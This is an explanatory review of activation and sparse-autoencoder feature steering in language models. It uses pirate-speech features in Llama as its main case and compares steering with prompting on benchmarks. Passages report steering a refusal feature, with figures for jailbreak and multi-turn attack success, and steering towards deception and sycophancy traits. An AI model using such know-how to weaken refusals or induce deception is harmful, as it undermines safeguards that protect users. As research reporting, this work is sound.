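# Steering chat models with style features: pirate speech and the evidence on how far it generalises

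## What it means to switch on a style feature

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering numbers inside the model while it runs. In one case, a user types "Hello. How are you?" to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, while a program raises the value of one internal feature labelled "Pirate-related language and themes". The model replies "Ahoy, matey!" and continues in a pirate's voice, although nothing in the prompt asks for one.

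The example comes from the documentation of Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting and editing models. Llama 3 8B Instruct is a chat model, meaning that its developer trained it further to answer users as an assistant. Without edits, it answers a greeting the way most assistants do. In the example, it talks like a pirate because its residual stream has been edited.

### The residual stream

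A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

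Information also moves from earlier tokens to later ones, but never backwards. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model's numbers are the same in both sentences, because it has not yet processed the words that show whether "bar" means a pub or a rod. An edit to one token's numbers can therefore change what the model computes at later tokens, but not at earlier ones.

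A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Steering relies on the idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. For example, the more a passage has to do with pirates, the further its tokens lie along some pirate direction. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the hypothesis remains somewhat contested. Using it also requires a way to find the directions.

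### Sparse autoencoders

Looking at the numbers one by one doesn't help much. A model seems to represent far more concepts than it has numbers per token, so it packs them in as overlapping directions, and any single number takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the packing. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes one that the company trained on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Write h for the residual stream at one token. An encoder turns h into a longer list z, with one entry for each feature, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

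z = ReLU(E·h + b₁)

ĥ = D·z + b₂

E and D are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a constant times the sum of the entries of z. The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, so the network learns to rebuild each token's numbers from only a few features, which is what "sparse" refers to.

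O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, enforced sparsity more directly. Their autoencoder for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, had 24,576 features, eight for every number in the stream. It kept only the 32 strongest at each token, or about one in 770.

Each column of D is a direction in the residual stream. To raise a feature is to push h along its column.

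The autoencoder's approximation is never exact, so every token leaves an error, e = h − ĥ, which contains whatever the features failed to capture. The list of features isn't guaranteed to be complete either, and a model may well have a way of writing for which the autoencoder found no feature. Goodfire trained its autoencoder on a large collection of real chat conversations, because features learned from ordinary web text transferred less well to chat. Goodfire conjectures that the features which set the style of a reply tend to be active on the formatting tokens that separate the turns of a chat, which web pages don't have. If this is right, an autoencoder trained on web text could miss the features that a style experiment needs.

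### How a feature gets its label

Features come out of training as numbered columns without names. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an online article on steering, explains that their meanings have to be worked out afterwards, from the texts that activate each feature most or the tokens it makes more likely. When there are tens of thousands of features, another language model usually does this work. Goodfire collected passages for each feature from across the range of activation strengths and asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what they had in common. It then tested the labels. In the harder test, a language model received one label and four passages and had to pick the passage that activated the feature. The other three came from features with similar labels.

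Feature labels can be rough. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists a pirate feature for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with no chat training. The feature is active on 0.010 per cent of tokens and promotes tokens such as "Pirates", "overboard" and "Luffy" (the hero of a pirate manga). One of its two labels mentions pirates, while the other describes phrases about the identity or activities of a specific group or organisation. The feature also promotes "Parties", so the political movement called the Pirate Party may partly explain the second label.

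Larger models have several candidates. For the version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training, Neuronpedia lists a layer 8 feature for mythical creatures and pirate themes, and a layer 25 feature for pirates in the context of movies. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote both labels. "The pirate feature" could therefore refer to more than one feature, and these labels don't show whether raising the feature would change how a model talks or only what it talks about.

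The gap between a feature's label and its effect is general. O'Brien and colleagues note that labels describe the contexts in which a feature is active and can fail to predict what happens when someone raises it. Goodfire found that some features steer reliably while others that look very similar do little or nothing. It also found that Claude tends to label features on formatting tokens and punctuation as being about those tokens, missing the information the tokens store about the context. This is a problem for style features, which Goodfire conjectures are active on such tokens. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's main feature experiments with open autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering but concluded that the approach calls for major caution.

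Human labels are an alternative. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts, and looked for features whose activity predicted the tags. They then kept only the features that also scored above a threshold on a measure of influence over the model's output. This filter is useful because a feature can track a subject perfectly and still be useless for steering.

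### Directions from contrasting examples

The other common source of a direction needs no autoencoder. It starts from two sets of text, one with the wanted trait and one without, and subtracts the averages:

d = (mean of h over examples with the trait) − (mean of h over examples without it)

For pirate speech, one set of texts might hold answers in pirate dialect, and the other plain answers to the same questions. Subtracting the model's average activations on the plain set from those on the pirate set gives a difference-in-means vector. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to image generation in 2016 and dates its spread among researchers who study the internals of language models to late 2023. Style vectors, which target ways of writing, and persona vectors, which target character traits, come from similar contrasts.

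The experimenter chooses the trait in advance, so the labelling problem mostly goes away. But the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of examples, including unintended ones. AxBench, a benchmark for comparing steering methods on Google's Gemma 2 models, illustrates the problem. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 72 examples with the concept, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 without it, written by the Gemma model itself. A direction computed from those sets could reflect some of the difference between the two models' writing as well as the concept.

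### Adding and clamping

With a direction d in hand, the simplest edit is to add a multiple of it to the residual stream:

h' = h + a·d

The number a is the steering strength. Adding takes no account of how much of the feature was already present.

Clamping does. The program encodes h into feature values, overwrites the chosen feature's value v with a fixed target c, decodes the edited list and adds back the error e. Since everything untouched cancels out, the whole procedure reduces to

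h' = h + (c − v)·d

where d is the feature's column in the decoder. Clamping is therefore also an addition, but one whose size depends on the present value. O'Brien and colleagues treat the error term as optional in their general description. If a program leaves it out, the model loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and the output can change even where the clamp itself did nothing.

Goodfire calls the two modes nudging and pinning. Its quickstart guide describes nudging as shifting the feature's activation by a set amount, whereas its *Advanced Functionality* tutorial describes it as amplifying the activation where it is already present. The first description fits the opening example better, since a pirate feature should be barely active on "Hello. How are you?", leaving almost nothing to amplify.

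An invented example with three numbers per token shows the difference. Let d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and let the feature's value be the projection of h on d, which is 0.6 times the first number in h plus 0.8 times the second. (A real encoder has its own weights, offset and cut-off at zero, so real values do not change this neatly.) One prompt produces h = (2, 1, 0) and another h = (2.4, 3.2, 0).

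| h before the edit | Value before | Clamping to 5 | Adding 5d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | adds 3d, giving (3.8, 3.4, 0) and value 5 | gives (5, 5, 0) and value 7 |
| (2.4, 3.2, 0) | 4 | adds 1d, giving (3, 4, 0) and value 5 | gives (5.4, 7.2, 0) and value 9 |

Clamping brings both prompts to the same value by pushing one three times as hard as the other, while adding pushes both equally hard and leaves them at different values. Either way, the same setting can act differently on different prompts, even before the remaining layers process the result, and those layers do not respond in proportion to the push. If a prompt started at 6, clamping to 5 would subtract d and make the text less piratical.

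Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on AxBench, where a language model judges how well each reply shows the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, adding averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088. They also tried a clamp that only ever raises a value, which made no significant difference. Oddly, clamping to a small target affected the replies much as clamping to a large one did. They don't explain this, but the reason may be that their printed formula uses the value of v before the cut-off at zero. A feature that is off can then have a negative value, so even a small target requires a large push.

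Studies make the edit at different layers. Goodfire's autoencoder reads and edits Llama 3 8B at layer 19, O'Brien and colleagues worked after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, and Jørgensen and Hansen tried layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Only the layers above the edit receive the altered numbers directly. Goodfire applies its autoencoder at every position, and Jørgensen and Hansen clamp at every token, including the invisible marker that opens the text, so the edit covers the user's question as well as the model's reply. The reply feeds back into the model token by token, so after the first "Ahoy" the model is continuing a text that already sounds like a pirate. Some of the later pirate speech may come from that text, with the edit only adding to it.

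Steering strengths are not directly comparable across studies. Goodfire used a setting of 0.8 for its pirate, and the company's first demo scaled settings by each feature's largest observed value. O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature values to 10 or 12. Jørgensen and Hansen searched between 100 and 575 and chose a value for each feature separately, because they did not expect one value to suit them all.

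### Prompts and fine-tuning

The ordinary way to make a chat model talk like a pirate is a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation. It works because the model learned to follow instructions in training, which is why Jørgensen and Hansen think that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted replies and so changes its weights, the fixed numbers that all its computations use. Steering changes only the model's temporary activations, not the text or the weights. It ends when the program stops making the edit, and one number sets its strength. But it requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly work with open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Phi. At least at high strengths, it also puts the model into states that its training did not prepare it for.

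### Style and behaviour

Style is wording, tone and format, while behaviour is what the model asserts, chooses, refuses or does. A rough test for which has changed is to translate the steered reply into plain English and see whether it still differs from the unsteered one. "The moon be circlin' the Earth, matey" translates into an ordinary true sentence, so only style has changed. When O'Brien and colleagues raised a feature for philosophy in Phi-3 Mini, the model at one point claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. That claim is false however it is worded, so the model's behaviour had changed.

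Claiming to be a pirate is a borderline case between style and behaviour. Goodfire's opening reply includes the words "I'm just a pirate now!", and a plain-English version would still contain a false statement about who is speaking. By the definition, that makes the claim behaviour, but only in a limited sense, since people at a fancy-dress party also say they are pirates without being expected to act like them. In the company's second tutorial, which used a different pirate feature at a lower setting, the model wrote "I be a helpful assistant", so the dialect changed but the claimed identity did not. These are single replies that differ in both feature and strength, so we can't tell which of the two made the difference.

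Steering can affect facts in the same way. In Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), strong pirate steering led a larger Llama model to describe a galaxy in nautical units. Using knots is a stylistic choice, but the figures were also wrong, so the steering changed what the model asserted.

### Four senses of "generalise"

The claim that a style feature generalises can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

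The most modest claim about generalisation is that the style carries across topics. A feature that produces pirate speech in reply to "hello" should also produce it when the user asks for tax advice or a geometry proof. It might not, because the feature starts at a different value on each prompt, as in the toy example, so a strength tuned on greetings may be too weak or too strong for other prompts.

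A style may also persist across instructions and conversation turns. The test is whether the model still talks like a pirate when the system prompt requires formal English, after a user asks it to stop, or after twenty more exchanges.

Generalising across models can mean repeating the recipe on a second model, with a new autoencoder and a new feature, or transferring the direction itself. A direction from one model can't be used directly in another, because the models' lists of numbers differ in length and in what each position encodes. Wu and colleagues learned a conversion between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and the converted directions still steered the target model, though less well than directions trained on that model.

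In the strongest sense, a style feature generalises if it also changes the model's judgements, choices or refusals. For example, a model that talks like a pirate might also take a milder view of theft.

These tests can give very different results for the same feature. O'Brien and colleagues used several of them to study refusal, though refusal is not a style. They found their feature in a single refusal to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Clamping the feature to 12 raised Phi-3 Mini's refusal rate on a broad set of unsafe prompts from 58 to 96 per cent. It also cut the average success rate of attacks spread over several conversation turns from 56 to 33 per cent, and the same method gave similar results in Llama 3.1 8B. But Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell from 69 to 36 per cent. The researchers found no refusals among the test answers, so the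 model was attempting the questions and getting them wrong.

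## Demonstrations: the pirate feature in Llama 3

Goodfire published its pirate demonstrations in 2024, some in tutorials for programmers and some in research posts. It has since withdrawn its demo interface and its API, which programmers used to send prompts and edits to the models. A February 2026 notice calls both deprecated. Outside researchers can still work on two models without the API because Goodfire released its autoencoders for them, as described in its January 2025 post *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The release did not include an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, the model used in the tutorials.

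### Five search results

The quickstart tutorial for Llama 3 8B begins with a search. The programmer asks for features related to pirates, and the software returns five labels:

- Pirate-related language and themes
- Pirate characters and themes in fiction and role-playing games
- The model should roleplay as a pirate
- Mischievous behavior and troublemaking
- Mentions of rum, especially in pirate or cocktail contexts

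Goodfire got the "Ahoy, matey!" reply to a greeting by turning up the feature at the top of the list. The model also described itself as a "pirate-themed pirate" that had "donated me ship", and the printed reply breaks off after about thirty words. There is no unsteered reply to the same greeting for comparison, but the unsteered reply to a similar one ("hi, what is going on?") is ordinary assistant talk. Goodfire advised users to try several features and see what the model did.

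That advice makes sense because the search relies on labels, which often don't predict a feature's effect well. Goodfire also found that its autoencoders often contain several features that activate on similar text, which it calls "echo" features. Raising one of them was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour frequently required lowering more than one. This may be why one pirate feature was enough for the whole demonstration, even though the search had found at least three.

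The tutorial also shows how to find features by comparing example conversations. To build a joke-telling model, Goodfire contrasted a plain assistant reply with a pun about an alligator. But the example assigns the pun to the user instead of the assistant, and one of the features returned was "The user's turn to speak in a conversation". The comparison had apparently picked up who was speaking as well as the joke. Goodfire warns that a naive version of this search returns many spurious features, and reranks the results against a short description of what the programmer wants.

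### Pirate language and playing a pirate

The labels "Pirate-related language and themes" and "The model should roleplay as a pirate" suggest two ways of getting the same reply. The first feature is presumably active on text by or about pirates, while the second is presumably active after a user has asked the model to play one. If so, raising the second feature puts the model into something like the state that follows such a request, and the pirate speech then comes from its training in following instructions. Steering with that feature would then work much like prompting. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024) describes prompting in similar terms, as an attempt to activate features that a programmer could set directly.

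The choice affects what to expect on new prompts. A model that behaves as if someone had asked it to play a pirate would probably keep the dialect on any topic, since chat models can stay in character even when answering a tax question. It might also stop when the user tells it to, whereas a language feature involves no implied request for the user to cancel. The label covers themes as well as language, so raising the feature could also add ships and treasure to answers where they are irrelevant.

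None of the demonstrations tested these predictions, but Goodfire and others published replies generated using several pirate features. In its *Advanced Functionality* tutorial, Goodfire used a feature for fictional pirates on the same greeting and the role-play feature on a request about whales. LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models, raised two role-play features in the larger Llama 3.3 70B for its *ChatGoodfire* guide.

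| Model | Label of the raised feature | Setting | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Pirate-related language and themes | 0.8 | Greeting | Pirate speech; claims to be a pirate |
| Llama 3 8B | Pirate characters and themes in fiction and role-playing games | 0.6 | Greeting | Pirate speech; claims to be a helpful assistant |
| Llama 3 8B | The model should roleplay as a pirate | 0.5 | Talk about whales | Pirate speech; no claim about itself in the printed part |
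| Llama 3.3 70B | The assistant should adopt the persona of a pirate; The assistant should roleplay as a pirate | 0.4 and 0.3 | Tell a joke | Ordinary joke with a pirate ending; no claim about itself |

The only claim to be a pirate came from the language feature, although its label would lead one to expect only dialect, and such claims would be expected from the role-play features. This is weak evidence about the features, because the settings differed and so did the prompts. The greeting asks how the model is, which invites it to talk about itself, while the other prompts ask for a joke or for facts about whales. A fair comparison would send the same prompts to every feature, at strengths that produced equally heavy dialect, and then ask the model to stop.

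The LangChain reply is still the clearest example of a change in style alone. The model told a stock joke about a scarecrow who was "outstanding in his field", then added "Arrr! Hope that made ye laugh, matey!" The joke is intact without that ending, but reciting a well-known joke is very easy for a 70B model.

### The Andromeda series

Asking for facts is a harder test. In its post on Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy several times, raising a pirate feature further each time. Claude scored each response from 0 to 100, in units Goodfire called centiClaudes, on whether it was coherent and talked like a pirate. Goodfire doesn't name the feature in the text of the post or say how many replies there were at each strength.

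At a strength of 0.4, the model used a few elements of pirate speech. Near 0.5, the style shifted fully and Claude's score rose steeply. At 0.6, most of the astronomy facts were still correct, apart from the size of the galaxy. Many were wrong at 1.0 and all were wrong at 1.4, yet Claude continued to give high scores. According to the Goodfire documentation, settings typically lie between -1 and 1, so 1.4 is outside the usual range, but 1.0, where the model was already unreliable, is within it.

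The series is better evidence than a single reply because the question stays the same while the strength changes. It also fits poorly with one of Goodfire's selling points, made in its post on feature steering for engineers, that features allow continuous control where prompts often force a binary choice. Goodfire illustrated this with a chart of response length as a conciseness feature varied. Length may well respond gradually, but most of the pirate speech appeared between strengths of 0.4 and 0.5, so a developer who wanted only a hint of it might do as well to ask for that in the prompt.

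At a strength of 1.0, steering introduced factual errors as well as changing the style. The Andromeda Galaxy is approaching ours at roughly 110 kilometres per second, which a pirate could correctly give as 214,000 knots, but the steered model used nautical units with what Goodfire calls "far more mundane magnitudes".

Goodfire says the mechanism is unknown. The feature's direction may contain nautical subject matter along with the dialect, which would make the model more likely to write ship-sized numbers. The model may instead be playing a character who doesn't know any astronomy, or a strong enough push may damage recall whatever the feature is about. The nautical units suggest nautical subject matter in the feature's direction, but the loss of every fact at 1.4 looks more like general damage. Raising an unrelated feature equally strongly and asking the same question would help distinguish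 these explanations.

The joke feature in Llama 3 8B offers slight evidence that steering causes general damage. Goodfire nudged the feature by 0.5 and asked the model about the Moon. Among the puns, the model put the Moon about 2,000 miles away, when the true distance is about 239,000 miles. (The Moon's diameter is a little over 2,000 miles, so the model may have mixed up two facts.) The tutorial doesn't mention the mistake. A joking style doesn't require a wrong distance, which favours general damage as the explanation, but Goodfire didn't print an unsteered answer, and a model this small could have made the same error without steering.

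Strong steering can also move an answer off topic without making it false. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, the unsteered model used both "he" and "she". At a steering factor of 5, it wrote about gender dynamics in nursing, and at 12, it wrote about the representation of men and women in education.

### What the judge missed

Claude's high score at strength 1.4 was not exactly a mistake, because the question was only whether the response was coherent and sounded like a pirate. A response can meet both conditions and still get every fact wrong, so the score is misleading when read as a measure of how well steering works. A developer who chose the strength with the highest score could unknowingly end up with a model that no longer gives a single correct fact.

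Goodfire itself pointed out the problem and suggested asking the judge to check facts or scoring accuracy separately. It added that there may be other pitfalls. Checking facts requires a judge with the relevant knowledge, which is easy to find for questions about a famous galaxy but harder for obscure ones.

A broader evaluation by Goodfire had a similar gap. For the January 2025 release, the company steered its models towards behaviours such as "talk like a pirate", melancholy and anxiety, and tested them on greetings, creative writing and factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each response from 0 to 10 for behavioural coherence and relevance to the task. A test across topics needs this variety of prompts, but the announcement doesn't report the scores. A reply could also score well on relevance if it discussed the right galaxy but gave the wrong size for it. AxBench's criteria don't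 include factual accuracy either.

### Rules that depend on a feature

Goodfire's later documentation uses features to detect behaviour as well as to control it. A program can monitor a feature while the model runs and make an edit only when the feature's value passes a threshold. In Goodfire's *Quickstart* for Llama 3.3 70B, the program raises joke features when pirate features are active, to make the model funny whenever it talks like a pirate. Goodfire was unsure about the resulting joke and added another rule that stops the reply if the pirate features go above 0.75.

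The user's request in that example is "Tell me about pirates." The ambiguity in the labels matters here because a plain-English history of piracy could activate a feature for pirate themes as easily as a string of "arrrs" could. A rule meant for pirate speech might then cut off the history. Goodfire's example doesn't show whether pirate speech or the topic of piracy activated the feature.

A rule can also have pirate speech as its result instead of its condition. In Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality* tutorial, a rule set the role-play feature in Llama 3 8B to 0.5 only if a feature for whales had exceeded 0.1 in the prompt or the reply. The model answered a question about squids in ordinary English, but began its answer about whales with "Whales, matey!" The rule was meant to keep the style from spreading to other topics, and it did so in this test, which had one reply to each question.

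According to the Goodfire reference pages, programmers can also join conditions with "and" or "or", or describe a condition in words and let the software choose the features. One example rule produces pirate speech only when the model talks about both whales and penguins. But the whale threshold varies across three examples (0.1, 0.3 and 0.75), and the documentation has no figures on how often a rule fires when it shouldn't or fails to fire when it should.

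Such figures would also be useful because a conditional rule uses one autoencoder both to detect and to steer, and the two tasks may suit different autoencoders. In its post on Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire reported that steering works better with narrower, sparser autoencoders near the middle of the model, while detecting what a text contains is likely to benefit from broader ones early or late in the model.

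### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known steering demonstration came a few months before Goodfire's and used a topic feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. One feature was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. When the researchers clamped it to ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. By contrast, Goodfire's first interface didn't let users set a feature above its observed maximum.

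Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* describes some typical answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

A topic feature is meant to change content, so Golden Gate Claude's mention of the bridge toll was an intended effect. A wrong size for Andromeda is a side effect, because the pirate feature was only supposed to change the model's voice. Golden Gate Claude therefore doesn't show whether a model can change its voice without getting facts wrong.

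Anthropic's bridge demonstration is more informative about identity. Anthropic stressed that it hadn't asked the model to play-act or added a system prompt telling it to pretend to be a bridge. The feature it raised represents a landmark and has no obvious connection with role-play, yet the model described itself differently. So Llama 3 8B's claim that it is "just a pirate now" needn't mean that the edit worked through an implied request to play a pirate. Strengthening a subject's feature enough may be sufficient to make a model describe itself as that subject.

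### Limits of the demonstrations

One reply is enough to show that raising a feature can make a model talk like a pirate. The examples are a poor guide to how often this happens, because Goodfire chose features that worked and didn't say how many it had tried. The prompts covered a greeting, a joke, whales and a galaxy. None of the printed examples has a user who objects, a system prompt that calls for formal English, a long conversation or a choice with anything at stake.

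The successes in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B suggest the method works on more than one model. But both are Llama models, and the same company trained both autoencoders.

The demonstrations also lack controls. To credit the pirate feature with the effect, one would want to see the same prompts run with no edit, with an equally strong push in a random direction, and with a short instruction to talk like a pirate. The comparison with the instruction matters most to anyone choosing a method. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a later attempt to recreate the bridge demonstration with an open model, found that steering worked less well than a simple system prompt. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested Goodfire's automatic feature selection on a set of 30 prompts for ten behaviours.

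Goodfire was demonstrating its own product and had an API to sell. In the post for engineers, the company said that programming with features can be "significantly more powerful" than prompting and fine-tuning alone. It deserves some credit for publishing the failure at 1.4, which it could have left out by ending the chart at 1.0. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic later described its own early steering experiments as "qualitative" and said that their purpose was to see whether outputs changed in intuitive ways.

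Ronge and colleagues object that researchers use such experiments both to confirm that a feature's label is right and to prove that they can control the model. A few well-chosen examples are weak evidence for both claims. In Ronge and colleagues' own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They tested a different model from Claude 3 Sonnet, so their findings can't show that Anthropic's results were fragile in the same way. But they give reason to doubt that a setting that works on "Hello. How are you?" will work on the next prompt.

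## Benchmark comparisons of steering with prompting

A developer who wants a model to talk like a pirate can ask for that in the system prompt, so steering is only useful if it produces the style at least as well as prompting does, or offers something prompting can't. Several studies have compared the two methods on sets of ten to several hundred behaviours or concepts, mostly in models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Prompting won most of these comparisons, but the size of its lead varied widely depending on how the researchers chose their steering directions and how strongly they applied them.

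### Fifty behaviours, including pirates

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to produce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including pirates. The others ranged from vegan advocacy and extraversion to deception, writing in capital letters and impersonating Marie Curie. They used difference-in-means vectors, not sparse autoencoder features. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that asked for it and five that asked for the opposite or something neutral, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. They took the vector from layer 15 and added it at the same layer, at strengths from 1 to 20, while the model answered new questions.

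The alternative to steering was a plain instruction that began with "You are", described the persona and then asked the question. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored every reply from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the trait, and gave separate scores for coherence and for relevance to the question.

| Group of behaviours | Steered Llama | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
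| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth group, style and format cues, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than the prompt at making the model write in capitals.

Steered replies were also much less coherent and relevant. Their mean coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 with prompting, and their mean relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These means cover all the behaviours, so they don't show how readable the replies were in the two groups where steering did slightly better than prompting.

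In the table, steering lowered the score of the archetype group, which includes pirates, by more than 20 points. This drop may not reflect the result for pirates, because the group also contains vegans, athletes, artists and religious people, and Bas and Novak don't discuss the pirate's own score.

### Which strengths went into the averages

The averages may understate what steering can do. As steering strength increased, the trait score rose to a peak at a low to moderate setting and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. An average over all strengths from 1 to 20 would therefore include many incoherent responses that no developer would accept.

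Bas and Novak don't say which strengths the group averages cover, and their descriptions are hard to reconcile. They report that in the strength experiment, archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier. But in the table, personality traits average almost 24 points more than archetypes. If both statements describe the same runs, personality traits must peak at or above their average of 90.8. The archetype peak would be higher still, and so above the 88.7 that prompting achieved. On that reading, steering at a well-chosen strength shows an archetype's traits at least as clearly as prompting does.

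But a group that declines early could hardly average 90.8 over strengths up to 20, which suggests that the averages come from a narrower range. The mean coherence of 49.3 suggests that the range was not narrowed, since careful selection would have avoided strengths with such low coherence. The published numbers don't show which range was used, so 67.1 is a poor estimate of how well steering can produce pirate speech.

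It is also unclear which models Bas and Novak prompted. The methods section lists GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, the results section lists GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, and an appendix caption refers to Llama 2 70B. If GPT-4.1 was one of the prompted models, it was grading its own replies. Bas and Novak also give a total of 2,000 training examples, but ten prompts times 20 questions makes 200 per behaviour and 10,000 in all.

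### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak explain the group differences by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. In their view, a vector can make a model more neurotic or more sycophantic because these are general tendencies that affect whatever it writes. But the vector can't supply Marie Curie's biography or a pirate's vocabulary if these are not already active in the context.

This explanation seems doubtful for pirates. Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.7 on archetypes after a one-line description, so it has already learned how such characters talk, and steering only has to elicit that knowledge. Goodfire's feature did this in Llama 3 8B without any mention of pirates in the prompt. The explanation also doesn't fit the failure to steer models to write in capital letters, which requires no knowledge of the world. Bas and Novak attribute that failure to the syntactic planning that writing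 in capitals demands, so the explanation needs a second mechanism.

Several other differences between the groups could have produced the same pattern. Chat models are trained to be agreeable and conscientious, so some personality traits may score highly without steering, and the comparison has no unsteered model as a baseline. Among the misalignment behaviours, hallucination gained the most from steering, scoring over 60 points higher than with prompting. But an over-steered model makes things up whatever behaviour it is steered towards, as Goodfire's pirate did about Andromeda, so a high hallucination score could partly reflect damage to the model. The comparison also steered at only one layer. Bas and Novak acknowledge that different behaviours may be easiest to steer at different depths, and that a sweep over layers might improve the results for some of the groups that did badly.

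A more direct test would be to steer the model to act as Marie Curie, ask it about her life, and compare its answers with the unsteered model's. If the steered model still got the facts right while its trait score stayed low, missing knowledge couldn't be the cause of the low score.

Bas and Novak also tested whether they could predict how well a vector steers from how far apart its positive and negative examples lie. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and trait score was -0.045 (p = 0.756). With so few points, the 95 per cent interval runs from about -0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a strong relationship but not a weak one. It is also unclear what they correlated, because they describe separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores.

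The number of examples seemed to matter more. For the vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets could be used at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

### AxBench

Sparse autoencoders, the source of Goodfire's pirate features, did badly on AxBench. Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from Neuronpedia's labels for existing features. This should have favoured the autoencoders, since every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it. For each concept, the steered model answered ten instructions from a public collection at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for that concept and the other five to score it. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a separate prompt for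 each concept.

The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of its three criteria, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply's overall score is zero if any of its three ratings is zero. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a reply rated 1, 1 and 1 scores 1, the lowest possible score above zero.

Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894, difference in means 0.239 and the autoencoder features 0.165. Since a reply's lowest possible score above zero is 1, an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six steered replies scored above zero on all three criteria. For prompting, the share was between 45 and 89 per cent. The fine-tuning methods scored from 0.615 to 0.741. ReFT-r1, a vector that Wu and colleagues trained on example replies, scored highest of the steering methods, at 0.543.

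Prompting also improved much more with the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma 2 2B to about 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, while the autoencoder features scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on both.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the labels. Neuronpedia's automatic labelling tends to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas, so the judge may score the text for one concept while the feature produces another. They tried to correct for this by choosing, for each concept, the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Detection scores rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering scores fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

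### Choosing features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the difference between recognising a concept and producing it into a selection rule. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. To test a feature, they first project its decoder column onto the model's vocabulary, which gives a list of the 20 tokens that it should promote. They then run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature turned up very high, and find the token from the list that ranks best among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains V tokens, they compute

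P = (1 − r/V)·p

The output score is P with the feature raised minus P without it. A score close to 1 means the edit makes the model almost certain to write that token next, and a score near 0 means the edit has little effect on the listed tokens.

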